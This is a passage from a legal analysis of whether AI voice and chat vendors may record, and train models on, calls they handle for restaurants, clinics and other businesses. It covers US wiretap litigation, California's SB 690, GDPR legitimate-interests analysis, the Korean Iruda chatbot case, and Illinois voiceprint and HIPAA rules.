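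This is a good reading of the text, but nearly every company that hosts other people's data is technically able to copy it, so a vendor that doesn't use the calls for itself may be treated the same as one that does. The extension test avoids this problem, but a caller can't see how the vendor uses the calls and may have trouble alleging that use in any detail before the lawsuit begins.

A vendor that does train on the calls is likely to count as an outsider under either test. The cases in the table follow this pattern. Most come from Illston's order, and the last two come from Maatman and colleagues and from Farley and Saladrigas.

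| Case | Vendor's service | Alleged use by the vendor | Did the judge treat the vendor as a possible outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams v. What If Holdings (2022) | Recording software | Only storage | No |
| Yockey v. Salesforce (2023) | Customer chat | Nothing beyond passing the chats to the deployer | No |
| Cody v. Ring (2024) | Customer chat | "Generalized and vague" claims of harvesting chats | No |
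| Yockey v. Salesforce (2024) | The same chat | Training its AI models | Yes |
| Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services (2024) | Recording and analyzing Capital One's calls | Terms allowed improving Amazon's AI | Yes |
| Jones v. Peloton (2024) | Website chat | Improving its AI | Yes |
| Valencia v. Invoca (2025) | Recording and analyzing calls | Use for its own purposes | Yes |

The two Yockey rulings make the best comparison because they involved the same software. The first complaint failed even under the capability test. The second succeeded after the plaintiff added details of how Salesforce used the messages to train its models. Farley and Saladrigas say plaintiffs' lawyers look for such details in vendors' marketing. A vendor that advertises to restaurants that its system learns from every call gives plaintiffs the kind of allegation the first complaint lacked.

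A vendor could reduce the risk by training a separate model for each restaurant on that restaurant's calls alone. It would then have a better claim to be the restaurant's tool, at least under the extension test. But it would lose the benefit of pooling calls from all its customers.

### Ambriz v. Google

Misael Ambriz phoned Verizon's customer service, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. Google's virtual agent spoke to him first. He alleges that the software then stayed on the line, transcribing his conversation with a human employee and suggesting replies to the employee.

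Ambriz's first complaint failed in June 2024. Section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents when they are running the phone company's services, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Ambriz v. Google* (2024) that Google had acted as Verizon's agent. She doubted that he could fix the problem but let him try.

The amended lawsuit involved calls to several companies, including Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot (Top Class Actions, 2025). Most of them aren't phone companies, so Google needed other defenses. It mainly argued that the product is merely a "fancy tape recorder" with no human eavesdropping, in the words of a headline on Law360's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* page. Google also said that it had not trained its models on the calls and could do so only with its business customers' permission (Goodwin, 2025).

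On February 10, 2025, Lin adopted the capability test and let the case continue. Google had argued that its contract bans training without a customer's permission. As National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) explains, Lin reasoned that Google is still able to train if its terms allow training once a customer agrees.

Judge Lin rejected Google's other defenses, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google argued that software can't wiretap anyone because it is not a "person", but a corporation is legally a person and acts through its technology. Google also argued that the plaintiffs hadn't shown an interception in transit, but Lin found it sufficient that they alleged the software transcribed calls and identified callers' intentions in real time. She also held that a smartphone counts as a telephone instrument.

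Lin's reasoning about permission could extend to companies further down the supply chain, such as OpenAI. Account owners can turn on data sharing with OpenAI, so a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI is as "capable" of training on a phone agent's calls as Google was.

The case was still at the complaint stage in 2026. In March the plaintiffs filed a second amended complaint about calls to Verizon (MLex, *Second amended US complaint filed in wiretap case against Google*, 2026), and Google again asked the court to dismiss the case. In August the plaintiffs replied that Google can't rely on consent from the policies of the companies they had phoned (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). This dispute matters to every vendor that relies on its business customers to get callers' consent, since a business may try to do so through a privacy policy that few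 callers have read.

### Taylor v. ConverseNow and the Otter litigation

Illston also adopted the capability test when she allowed Taylor's lawsuit to proceed in August 2025. But ConverseNow's own statements about using calls to improve its products showed more than a theoretical ability to use them, which distinguished the case from Graham. ConverseNow would probably have lost this point under the extension test too.

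ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the call, because Domino's had routed the call to ConverseNow's servers and Taylor had spoken only to its agent. Illston rejected this because, according to Taylor, customers call Domino's and believe they are talking to Domino's. She also thought Taylor had plausibly alleged that ConverseNow acted on purpose, because it had tailored its technology to Domino's phone and data systems.

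The argument may still succeed in another case. In Ribas, a third person listened to two others talking, whereas Taylor spoke only with ConverseNow's agent. She knew that whoever answered could hear her but, by her account, didn't know who that was. Restaurants have long hired outside call centers whose staff answer in the restaurant's name, and it would be odd to call each of those employees an eavesdropper. One possible reply is that call center staff don't usually use what callers tell them to build a product for other restaurants. If an appeals court accepted the call center comparison, vendors whose agents handle the whole call would be safer than vendors whose software listens to a human employee's calls.

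In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation involves software that listens to other people's conversations. Otter argued that it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee found it plausible that Otter had kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, such as developing machine-learning models. According to Baird Holm, the plaintiffs could therefore keep arguing that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Their theory doesn't depend on the capability test, because they alleged actual use.

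Lee also let the federal wiretap claim and a claim under Illinois's voiceprint law go forward, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, with permission to amend. Several plaintiffs had failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Someone who joins a large meeting with strangers may find this harder to show than someone in a private conversation.

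### Whether anyone was harmed

Vendors can also argue that training on a call hurts nobody. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. If a model learns only general patterns from thousands of pizza orders, it isn't obvious what any one customer has lost.

In Popa v. Microsoft (August 2025), the federal appeals court for the western states accepted an argument of this kind. Microsoft's Clarity software had recorded how a visitor used a website, and she sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law. The judges found that she had identified no "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private information" in the recorded data. They compared the software to a store clerk who watches customers to see how their shopping is going.

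Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that Popa and the capability test are likely to conflict. The ability to misuse data isn't the same as harm, so if federal courts require actual harm, plaintiffs in those courts may be unable to rely on capability.

The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different questions. The capability test determines whether the vendor was an outsider. The injury, if there is one, is that an outsider heard a private conversation, whether or not the vendor later trains on it. Lee took a similar view in the Otter case. She said at the hearing that she was "not persuaded" by the standing argument, as Miller (2026) reports in *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, and then found that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent could be an injury. The Illinois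 court in Lisota also found standing, because secret listening resembles intrusion upon seclusion, but it dismissed the claim on other grounds.

Still, plaintiffs need to be specific about what the company heard or read. In 2026 a California federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of secretly tracking people's email, chats and video calls through its Gemini assistant, because the plaintiffs had given too little detail about what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The case appears to be Thele v. Google, in which the plaintiffs allege that Google switched on Gemini's "Smart features" by default. They may amend their complaint. By the same logic, a caller who only asked a restaurant when it closes would have a much weaker case than Taylor, who read out her credit card number.

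If a vendor gets a caller's federal lawsuit dismissed for lack of standing, the caller may still be able to bring the same claim in state court. The standing requirement binds only federal courts, and California's statute allows people to sue without actual damages.

### What SB 690 changed

In 2026 California nearly exempted businesses from most of these rules. The bill, SB 690, was mainly a response to lawsuits over ordinary website tracking. Its sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, counted about 600 such suits in early 2025 and 4,000 some 18 months later, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026). Many of the suits relied on the rule against pen registers, devices that record which numbers a phone dials but not what anyone says. Plaintiffs' lawyers applied this rule to software that logs visitors' internet addresses.

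The original bill would also have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the rules on wiretapping and recording. Its definition of a business purpose came from California's consumer privacy law and included research for technological development and work to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" a service. A vendor that recorded calls to train its models would have had a good argument that it was exempt. The committee objected that the bill wasn't limited to websites and could protect companies that secretly recorded confidential conversations, and the bill's author agreed to narrow it.

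Governor Gavin Newsom signed the narrow version on September 30, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), allows only California's attorney general to sue private companies over pen registers on websites and apps. This limit also applies to pending claims in lawsuits filed in the two years before the law takes effect. The law doesn't change sections 631, 632 or 632.7, so it gives voice agents no new protection.

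It may even bring them more lawsuits. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) report in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* that plaintiffs' firms are already moving to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act. They note that section 631 is harder to use against websites because a plaintiff must show that someone intercepted the contents of a message in transit. This is much easier to allege when a phone agent is involved, because it can't take an order without processing the caller's words as they are spoken. Bleicher and Landis (2026) report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that plaintiffs continue to file suits over AI products that capture conversations, including Thompson v. SoundHound.

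The legislature may return to the subject. When Newsom signed the bill, he wrote that the act contains other old statutes "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants" (quoted in WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law*, 2026). Pan and colleagues think he meant the wiretapping rule, but an attempt to amend that rule stalled in 2025.

### What 100,000 calls could cost

California's statute entitles an injured person to $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. Few callers can prove a large financial loss, so $5,000 is the figure to multiply. If a vendor captured 100,000 calls unlawfully and each call counted as one violation, its exposure would be:

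$$100{,}000 \times \$5{,}000 = \$500 \text{ million}$$

This total overstates the risk for most vendors because many of the calls won't qualify. The table narrows it for a hypothetical vendor whose agent answers calls nationwide.

| Calls counted | Number | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 100,000 | $500 million |
| Calls from California | 12,000 | $60 million |
| California calls before the vendor added an adequate notice | 8,000 | $40 million |
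| Those in which the caller gave card details | 3,000 | $15 million |

The last row matters mainly for section 632, which requires a confidential conversation. A claim under section 631 could still include all 8,000 calls in the row above. The total could also rise, because a plaintiff might argue that one call violated both sections and should count twice.

How much callers actually recover also depends on whether they can sue as a group. Few people would hire a lawyer over one pizza order, so the large totals require a class action. A judge may refuse to allow one if the callers' circumstances differ too much, for example because some heard a notice and others didn't, or because the vendor changed its software halfway through. Companies often limit class actions by requiring their users to go to arbitration, but this works less well against bystanders, who usually haven't signed an agreement.

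Most such cases settle before anyone applies the full formula. According to the committee's analysis, businesses tend to settle quickly, regardless of the claim's strength, because the potential liability is so large. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which wanted the law changed, reported demands ranging from $20,000 to $5 billion. Aiello notes that Oracle settled a California privacy case in 2024 for more than $100 million and then left the advertising business.

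Leaving California calls out of its training set would help a vendor under the extension test, provided that it did not use the calls for any other purpose of its own. This might not help at all under the capability test, because the vendor would still have heard the calls and could still have trained on them. To be safer, the vendor would need either the callers' consent before the agent starts listening or a system that makes it technically unable to reuse what the agent hears.

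## Checking whether the recording may be used for training: data protection, voiceprint and health law

A vendor can record a call lawfully and still have no right to train on it. A restaurant might record calls to settle disputes over wrong orders, and every caller might hear a clear warning and stay on the line. Training on those recordings is a second use, which needs its own justification under data protection law. Further rules apply if the recordings contain health information or if the software measures the caller's voice.

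The EU's GDPR has the most detailed general rules. A business that sells to people in the EU has to follow it wherever its vendor stores the data, so a woman in Munich who asks a shop about a refund has rights over her conversation even if it is stored in the United States.

### Who answers for the training

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf and has to follow its instructions. While an agent takes a restaurant order, the restaurant is normally the controller and the agent's vendor is its processor.

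Training can make a processor a controller. *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from the French data protection regulator CNIL, classifies a company as a controller if it fine-tunes a model for its own purpose with a dataset it set up on its own initiative. If it does so without the restaurant's permission, it becomes a controller by breaking the rules. The EDPB (2022), the board of the EU's national data protection regulators, warns in its guidelines that a processor can face sanctions for exceeding its instructions.

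Pinsent Masons' *French guide provides path for processors to re-use others’ data* summarizes CNIL's advice on how a processor can get permission to reuse data. The restaurant must assess the particular reuse and then authorize it in writing. It can't give the vendor a general authorization in advance. A clause that lets a vendor "provide and improve our Services", accepted along with the rest of the standard terms, looks rather like a general authorization.

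Intercom promises to keep its obligations as a processor even for its anonymized training data. It could argue that the shops are instructing it to improve an agent they all use. But Intercom chooses which conversations to train on, owns the anonymized data and sells outside developers access to the model, so a regulator might well call it a controller. It would then need its own legal basis, and would have to inform people and answer their requests itself instead of sending them back to the shop.

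### Finding a legal basis

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and most of them don't fit commercial training. The vendor can't rely on a contract with the caller because it doesn't have one. A restaurant that takes a pizza order does have a contract with the caller, but it can't rely on that contract either, because it doesn't need to train a model to deliver the pizza.

The caller's consent would work, but a vendor that relies on the restaurant to collect it must be able to prove that the caller gave it. In *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), the French regulator CNIL rejects the usual shortcut of a contract clause obliging the other company to obtain consent. Such a clause doesn't show that anyone asked the caller. The chain of signed assurances from restaurant to vendor to model supplier would therefore be poor evidence in France.

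For most vendors, the only remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). It allows a company to use personal data for a genuine need of its own, unless the effect on the people concerned outweighs that need.

### Whether training fits the original purpose

Article 6(4) also requires any new purpose for the data to be compatible with the purpose it was collected for. The restaurant has to check this before it lets the vendor reuse the calls, and the vendor has to make sure it isn't accepting data that the restaurant plainly had no right to share. The table applies CNIL's five factors to a restaurant's phone orders.

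| Factor | How it applies to phone orders |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close if the calls improve the ordering agent, weaker if they go into a general model |
| Context and expectations | The caller knows the restaurant but may never have heard of the vendor |
| Type of data | Mostly harmless, but with card numbers, home addresses and some children's voices |
| Consequences for the caller | Usually none, unless the model repeats a detail |
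| Safeguards | Stronger if the vendor replaces names and numbers before training |

CNIL's advice to processors is fairly encouraging. For example, CNIL says a cloud provider's reuse of a client's data to improve its cloud services "could be considered compatible" with the purpose for which the data was collected, if the provider takes suitable precautions. Reusing the data to find new customers would most likely fail this test.

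CNIL doesn't require the compatibility test if the restaurant intended from the start to share calls so that the vendor could improve its algorithm, and told callers so when it collected the data. This doesn't help with calls the vendor already has. If those callers agreed to be recorded only for settling disputes, regulators generally expect the restaurant to ask them again before using the recordings for anything else.

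The GDPR also presumes that reusing data for research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose. CNIL doesn't accept that machine learning is "statistical" merely because it uses statistical techniques, since the aim is a working model, not aggregate figures. CNIL defines scientific research broadly, as work that produces new knowledge, but a vendor tuning its ordering agent would have trouble meeting even that definition.

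### The three steps of the legitimate-interests test

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how regulators should apply the legitimate interest test to AI models. The company must have a legitimate interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not override the company's.

Vendors should pass the first step easily. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real, but it can be commercial. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example. Regulators give a well-defined interest more weight later on, so "reducing mistakes in spoken food orders" is better than "providing new services", which CNIL gives as an example of an interest defined too broadly.

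The second step is harder to meet than it looks, because using personal data isn't necessary if the vendor could reach its goal with a model that involves none. The vendor should be able to show by experiment whether it needs the data. It could train one model on practice calls written by its staff, another on real calls with the identities replaced, and a third on the calls as recorded, then test all three on the same difficult orders. If the second and third do equally well, the vendor has no reason to keep the identities. If the first does just as well too, it has no reason to use the real calls. Jin and colleagues found that real conversations were only slightly more varied than one of the annotated datasets, which suggests that vendors shouldn't assume they know the result in advance.

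It isn't clear how well a less intrusive alternative to real data has to work. The EDPB considers whether it would work "just as effectively", but a footnote also quotes Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's top court, who argued in 2008 that an alternative only has to perform adequately. Suppose an agent trained on practice calls gets one more order in a hundred wrong than one trained on real calls. Under the first standard the vendor can use the real calls, but under Maduro's it may have to accept the extra mistakes.

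The third step weighs the vendor's interest against the caller's, and much depends on what the caller could reasonably expect. The EDPB lists several factors, and most of them count against a vendor whose name the caller has never heard:

- whether the person has a direct relationship with the company;
- whether the data was public or private;
- whether the company uses the data only to serve that person or to change the service for everyone;
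- whether the data is especially revealing, as financial and location data can be.

A privacy policy doesn't settle whether a company may train on a recording. The EDPB says that people don't necessarily expect a use just because a company's policy describes it. It also cites the 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest but doubted that this could justify using data on the scale Meta did.

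CNIL's guidance on the same test, *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), includes examples similar to the work of voice and chat vendors.

| Data and planned use | CNIL's view | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Online coaching chats, to fine-tune a chatbot | The company needs consent | People expect confidentiality and may share sensitive information |
| Private video meetings, to improve a meeting summarizer | People wouldn't reasonably expect it | The exchange is private |
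| Public forum posts, to build a search assistant for the forum | Generally acceptable | The company leaves out private messages and offers an opt-out in advance |
| Self-checkout video, to improve the system that spots mistakes | Generally acceptable | The shop limits re-identification, informs customers and lets them object easily |

The second example describes AI notetakers almost exactly, so a notetaker company that trains on private meetings in France should not rely on legitimate interests. A pizza order seems closest to the self-checkout example. But CNIL also distinguishes between building a tool for a company's own use and improving a product for sale, and ConverseNow sells its agent to many restaurants.

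A company whose case is weak can strengthen it with safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, giving people time to object between collecting the data and training on it, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason.

I think a vendor could pass this test for ordinary food orders if it replaced callers' identities, told them about the training and gave them an easy way to refuse. It would probably fail on the facts Eliza Taylor alleges, since she didn't know ConverseNow was involved, and for calls to a therapist, whatever the greeting said.

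### Sensitive data and the duty to inform

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, sexuality and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. The EDPB's opinion doesn't analyze this problem for AI models, but it repeats a ruling from the Meta case. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item makes the whole set subject to the prohibition.

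Restaurant calls can contain health information. If one caller in a thousand explains that an order must be gluten-free because of coeliac disease, a set of 100,000 calls contains roughly a hundred statements about someone's health. The exception for information that people have clearly made public doesn't cover a private phone call. The vendor therefore needs explicit consent or a very good filter, though any filter will miss some of these statements.

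A vendor that trains for its own purposes must also inform the people whose data it uses. When it receives the data from another company, Article 14 normally gives it at most a month to do so. There is an exception if informing people would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB interprets it narrowly, and a phone vendor can easily tell callers at the start of the call. CNIL also expects companies to explain where the data came from. According to datenschutz notizen's *The CNIL on AI and data subject information*, CNIL suggests linking to the original company's website as good practice.

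These duties can also affect the deployer. If a model still contains personal data from its training, the EDPB expects a business that deploys it to check whether its developer obtained the data lawfully, and to check more thoroughly where the risks are higher. A restaurant that buys an agent trained on other restaurants' calls should ask about those calls as well as its own.

### The argument over legitimate interests

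Vendors and their lawyers have a respectable case for training without consent. Andre Walter and Wouter Seinen of Pinsent Masons argue that privacy rules can delay worthwhile, low-risk uses of data, and that asking for permission every time adds to "consent fatigue". People who click through a dozen requests a day exercise little control over their data.

Requiring consent can also distort the data, because callers who are in a hurry or struggle with the language may be less likely to agree. An agent trained without their calls could serve them worse. CNIL accepts that benefits to the public can count in a company's favor, such as when speech recognition helps people with disabilities fill in forms. If the vendor also removes identities well, each caller loses little privacy while helping to make the agent slightly better for later callers.

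Regulators mainly reply that callers may not expect a use of their data even when the risk is low. The EDPB counts control over one's own data as an interest in itself, so a caller can have a valid objection even if the model never repeats a word of the call. An opt-out would also weaken the argument about distorted data, because most callers would stay in the training set.

EU lawmakers are deciding whether to change these rules. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed an article stating explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI. In April 2026 the national governments, acting through the Council of the EU, opposed the article, which Agence Europe reported as a final decision in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their May draft also left the article out, according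 to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On October 21 they agreed on a position that restores it as Article 88bis.

Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the article relies on Article 6(1)(f), which requires this. But the privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the companies' interests would generally win, and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing rights. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb also notes that the rule would reach people who were never customers of an AI company, which is the bystander's position.

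Cornelißen's reading of the legal mechanism seems sound, but noyb has a point about how it might work in practice. A regulator could find it harder to rule against a company once the law names AI training as a use that legitimate interests can support. A vendor would still have to account for callers who could not have expected their recordings to be used for training.

The Council's text would also let a company train on a dataset containing sensitive details if it hadn't set out to collect them and only traces remained. The company would have to delete any it found or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from other companies. This would help with the hundred coeliac callers' recordings, but not with calls that a vendor deliberately collects from clinics.

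Under another proposed article, data in which codes replace names wouldn't count as personal for an outside company that can't identify the people. A vendor that answered the calls itself would gain little from this while it still had the original recordings.

None of this is law yet, so a vendor planning a training run now has to meet the existing rules. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

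### Iruda

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, trained on private conversations without dealing with any of these issues. It ran two apps called Text At and Science of Love. According to Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*, users uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service, and paid for an analysis of how affectionate the other person was. Each chat also contained messages from that other person, who had not agreed to the app's terms.

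Scatter Lab used these chats to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. After complaints about Iruda's hateful remarks, people who had used Science of Love began to suspect that the chatbot contained their messages.

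Asia Economy's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* reports that Iruda produced real names and bank account numbers. Phone numbers and addresses also appeared in its chats. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that the company built Iruda's database from 100 million messages selected from its collection.

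The first Iruda could reply with sentences from that database, which real people had written, so it could expose a phone number without having memorized anything in its weights. The second version generates its own sentences, and Scatter Lab replaced the personal details in its training data, according to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. A vendor that lets its agent look up old transcripts during a call runs a risk similar to the first Iruda's, even if it never trains on them.

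Scatter Lab said it had acted within the privacy policy its users had accepted, but apologized for not explaining this well enough (Asia Economy's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*). The policy mentioned developing new services, but South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission decided that this wasn't enough, because someone seeking relationship advice wouldn't expect to be helping to build a chatbot. A policy that only says data may be used to "improve our services" has the same weakness.

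In April 2021 the commission found eight violations. Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The data included information on 200,000 children under 14, and some of the training data ended up on the public code-sharing site GitHub, as Verdict reported. The penalties totaled 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 15 cents per user.

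A civil court later ordered Scatter Lab to pay far more per person. On June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* explains that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that training was scientific research, defenses that vendors elsewhere also favor. The court awarded each affected person between 100,000 and 400,000 won (about $73 to $290). *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that Scatter Lab appealed the following month.

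Only a few hundred people joined the suit. If all 600,000 users had received the smallest award, the total would have been 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the regulator's penalty, without counting the people those users had chatted with.

Lovers' messages are much more private than pizza orders, and Scatter Lab did almost nothing to clean them, so the case is weak evidence of how often a careful vendor's model would leak private messages. It is a better guide to the legal arguments, because a vendor that relies on a vague purpose, weak de-identification or a claim to be doing research could lose for the same reasons.

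### China's rule on companion chats

China has since regulated services like Iruda. Its measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect on July 15, 2026, cover services that simulate a personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that under Article 16 of the final text, a provider may not train on sensitive personal information from users' interactions unless it obtains separate consent or another law allows it. Providers must also let users copy and delete their chat history.

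The final rule is narrower than the draft, which would have required people to opt in before a provider used any of their interaction data (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*). The measures also expressly exclude customer service, so Article 16 does not cover an agent that takes orders or answers questions about a bill. China's general data protection law still applies to such an agent.

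### California's rule for service providers

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, and California's privacy law restricts vendors much less than the GDPR does. It treats a vendor that handles data for a business as a "service provider", roughly the equivalent of a processor. According to IAPP's *CNIL sets parameters for processors' reuse of data for product improvement*, a Californian service provider may combine data from several businesses to build or improve its own services, whereas a European processor breaks the law if it starts deciding for itself how to use the data.

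Section 7050 of the state's privacy regulations allows the vendor to use the data internally to improve the services it is providing to the business, even if their contract doesn't mention this. But the vendor may not use the data to perform services for somebody else. In the regulations' example, an email marketing company may study how people respond to one client's emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send emails for another client.

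By this reasoning, a vendor can probably use one restaurant's calls to teach a shared agent how people ask for extra cheese. The same reasoning would not allow the agent to use a caller's address from one chain to greet her by name at another. A model that memorized the address could do much the same by accident. Since 2025, California's definition of personal information has also included information held in AI systems that can output it, so a vendor can't assume that personal data stops being personal once it is in a model's weights.

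The rule also seems to allow improvements only to services the vendor provides to that business. Using restaurant calls to build an unrelated product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, would be hard to defend.

This permission doesn't protect a vendor from California's wiretapping law. Several judges applying that law have counted the same use as a sign that the vendor is an outsider. A vendor can therefore comply fully with the state's privacy regulations and still face a claim for $5,000 per call. Smaller restaurants may fall outside the privacy law, which mainly covers businesses with large revenues or data on many people, but the wiretapping law has no such threshold.

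### Changing the terms afterwards

The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies that treat consumers deceptively or unfairly. In February 2024 its staff warned AI companies that it could be deceptive or unfair to start training on people's data and announce it only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. The warning isn't a binding rule, but the commission has long taken this view. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for renting out customers' information after promising not to, and for applying a looser privacy policy to data it already had.

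A vendor can avoid this problem by applying new terms only to new conversations. It then needs to record which terms applied to each call, because a training set drawn from several years may contain calls the vendor collected under different promises.

This theory is harder to apply to bystanders, because the vendor usually promised them nothing, but the restaurant may have. If the restaurant promises in its privacy policy to share customers' details only to fulfill their orders, a vendor's training could make that statement false.

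The commission can also find a practice unfair even if the company broke no promise. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Callers who don't know about the training can't avoid any injury it causes. Substantial injury is harder to show if the model learns only general patterns. Only the commission can enforce this law, so callers can't bring such a case themselves.

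### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints. Before a company collects one, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Since a 2024 amendment, a caller can recover only once, even if the company collects their voiceprint by the same method on every call.

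Plaintiffs have brought claims under this law against ConverseNow and Domino's, and against Walmart. The Otter plaintiffs' voiceprint claim has survived a motion to dismiss. The main dispute in such cases is whether the software made a voiceprint, because an ordinary recording isn't one.

The answer depends on how the software works. A program that only transcribes speech turns sound into words and doesn't need to know who is talking. A program that labels the speakers in a meeting converts each stretch of speech into a list of numbers describing the voice. It then compares two lists, *v* and *w*, for example by the angle between them:

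$$\text{similarity}(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

A result close to 1 suggests the same speaker. If the vendor discards the lists after the meeting, they only separate one voice from another, but if it keeps them, it can look for the same voice in later calls, which makes the lists much more like a voiceprint. kea recognizes returning customers by their phone numbers, so it avoids this particular question.

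Courts have not settled what voice software must be able to do before Illinois's biometric privacy law applies. In Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022), a federal judge in Chicago let a customer's suit continue because he had plausibly alleged that an automated drive-through analyzed identifying features of his voice. Vendors can cite Zellmer v. Meta (2024), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that the law doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone. An auditor should ask the vendor's engineers whether any part of the system computes similar measurements from voices, and how long it keeps them.

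The law also forbids companies to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" biometric data, even with consent. This ban doesn't necessarily prevent companies from training a commercial model on voiceprints. In Vance v. Microsoft (2021), a federal judge dismissed a claim based on the use of face data to improve products, because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the products gave anyone access to the data. A speech model that could reproduce a caller's voice would be a harder case.

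A vendor can avoid most of this by training only on transcripts, provided no earlier step created a voiceprint. But transcripts lose the accents, pauses and background noise that make the audio useful. The law exempts many banks and information that a healthcare provider captures from patients.

### Patients' calls

The federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) apply when a covered dentist or clinic uses an AI receptionist. The vendor signs a business associate agreement that limits what it can do with patients' information. Even the fact that someone phoned to book a root canal is health information if the vendor can tell who called.

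The agreement generally can't let the vendor use the information in ways that HIPAA would forbid for the clinic. As an exception, it can let the vendor use the information for its own management and administration, and a vendor might argue that this includes improving its software. That argument is risky when the result is a product for other customers, because the exception is meant to help the vendor run its business, not to supply it with training data.

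De-identification is the safer way because HIPAA no longer restricts the use of information once a vendor has properly de-identified it. But the vendor may de-identify a clinic's data for its own purposes only if the agreement allows it, so an auditor should look for that permission in writing. Under HIPAA, either an expert must determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the vendor must remove 18 types of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The 18 types include names, phone numbers, most dates and voiceprints, which makes audio much harder to de-identify than text.

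Fin's policy of leaving out every business with a business associate agreement avoids these difficulties, but only if the clinic has signed one. If a dentist installs an ordinary chat agent without telling the vendor that patients will use it, the patients' messages could enter the training set.

Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, but a violation can still matter in court. In lawsuits over tracking software on hospital websites, patients have argued that disclosing health information in breach of HIPAA is a separate wrong that defeats one-party consent under the federal Wiretap Act. Judges have disagreed about this argument. If it succeeds, a clinic's consent to a vendor hearing its calls would not protect a vendor that later misuses them. Megan Lisota's new allegation that RingCentral trains its own models on dental patients' calls could raise a similar issue.

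## Telling people and asking for consent

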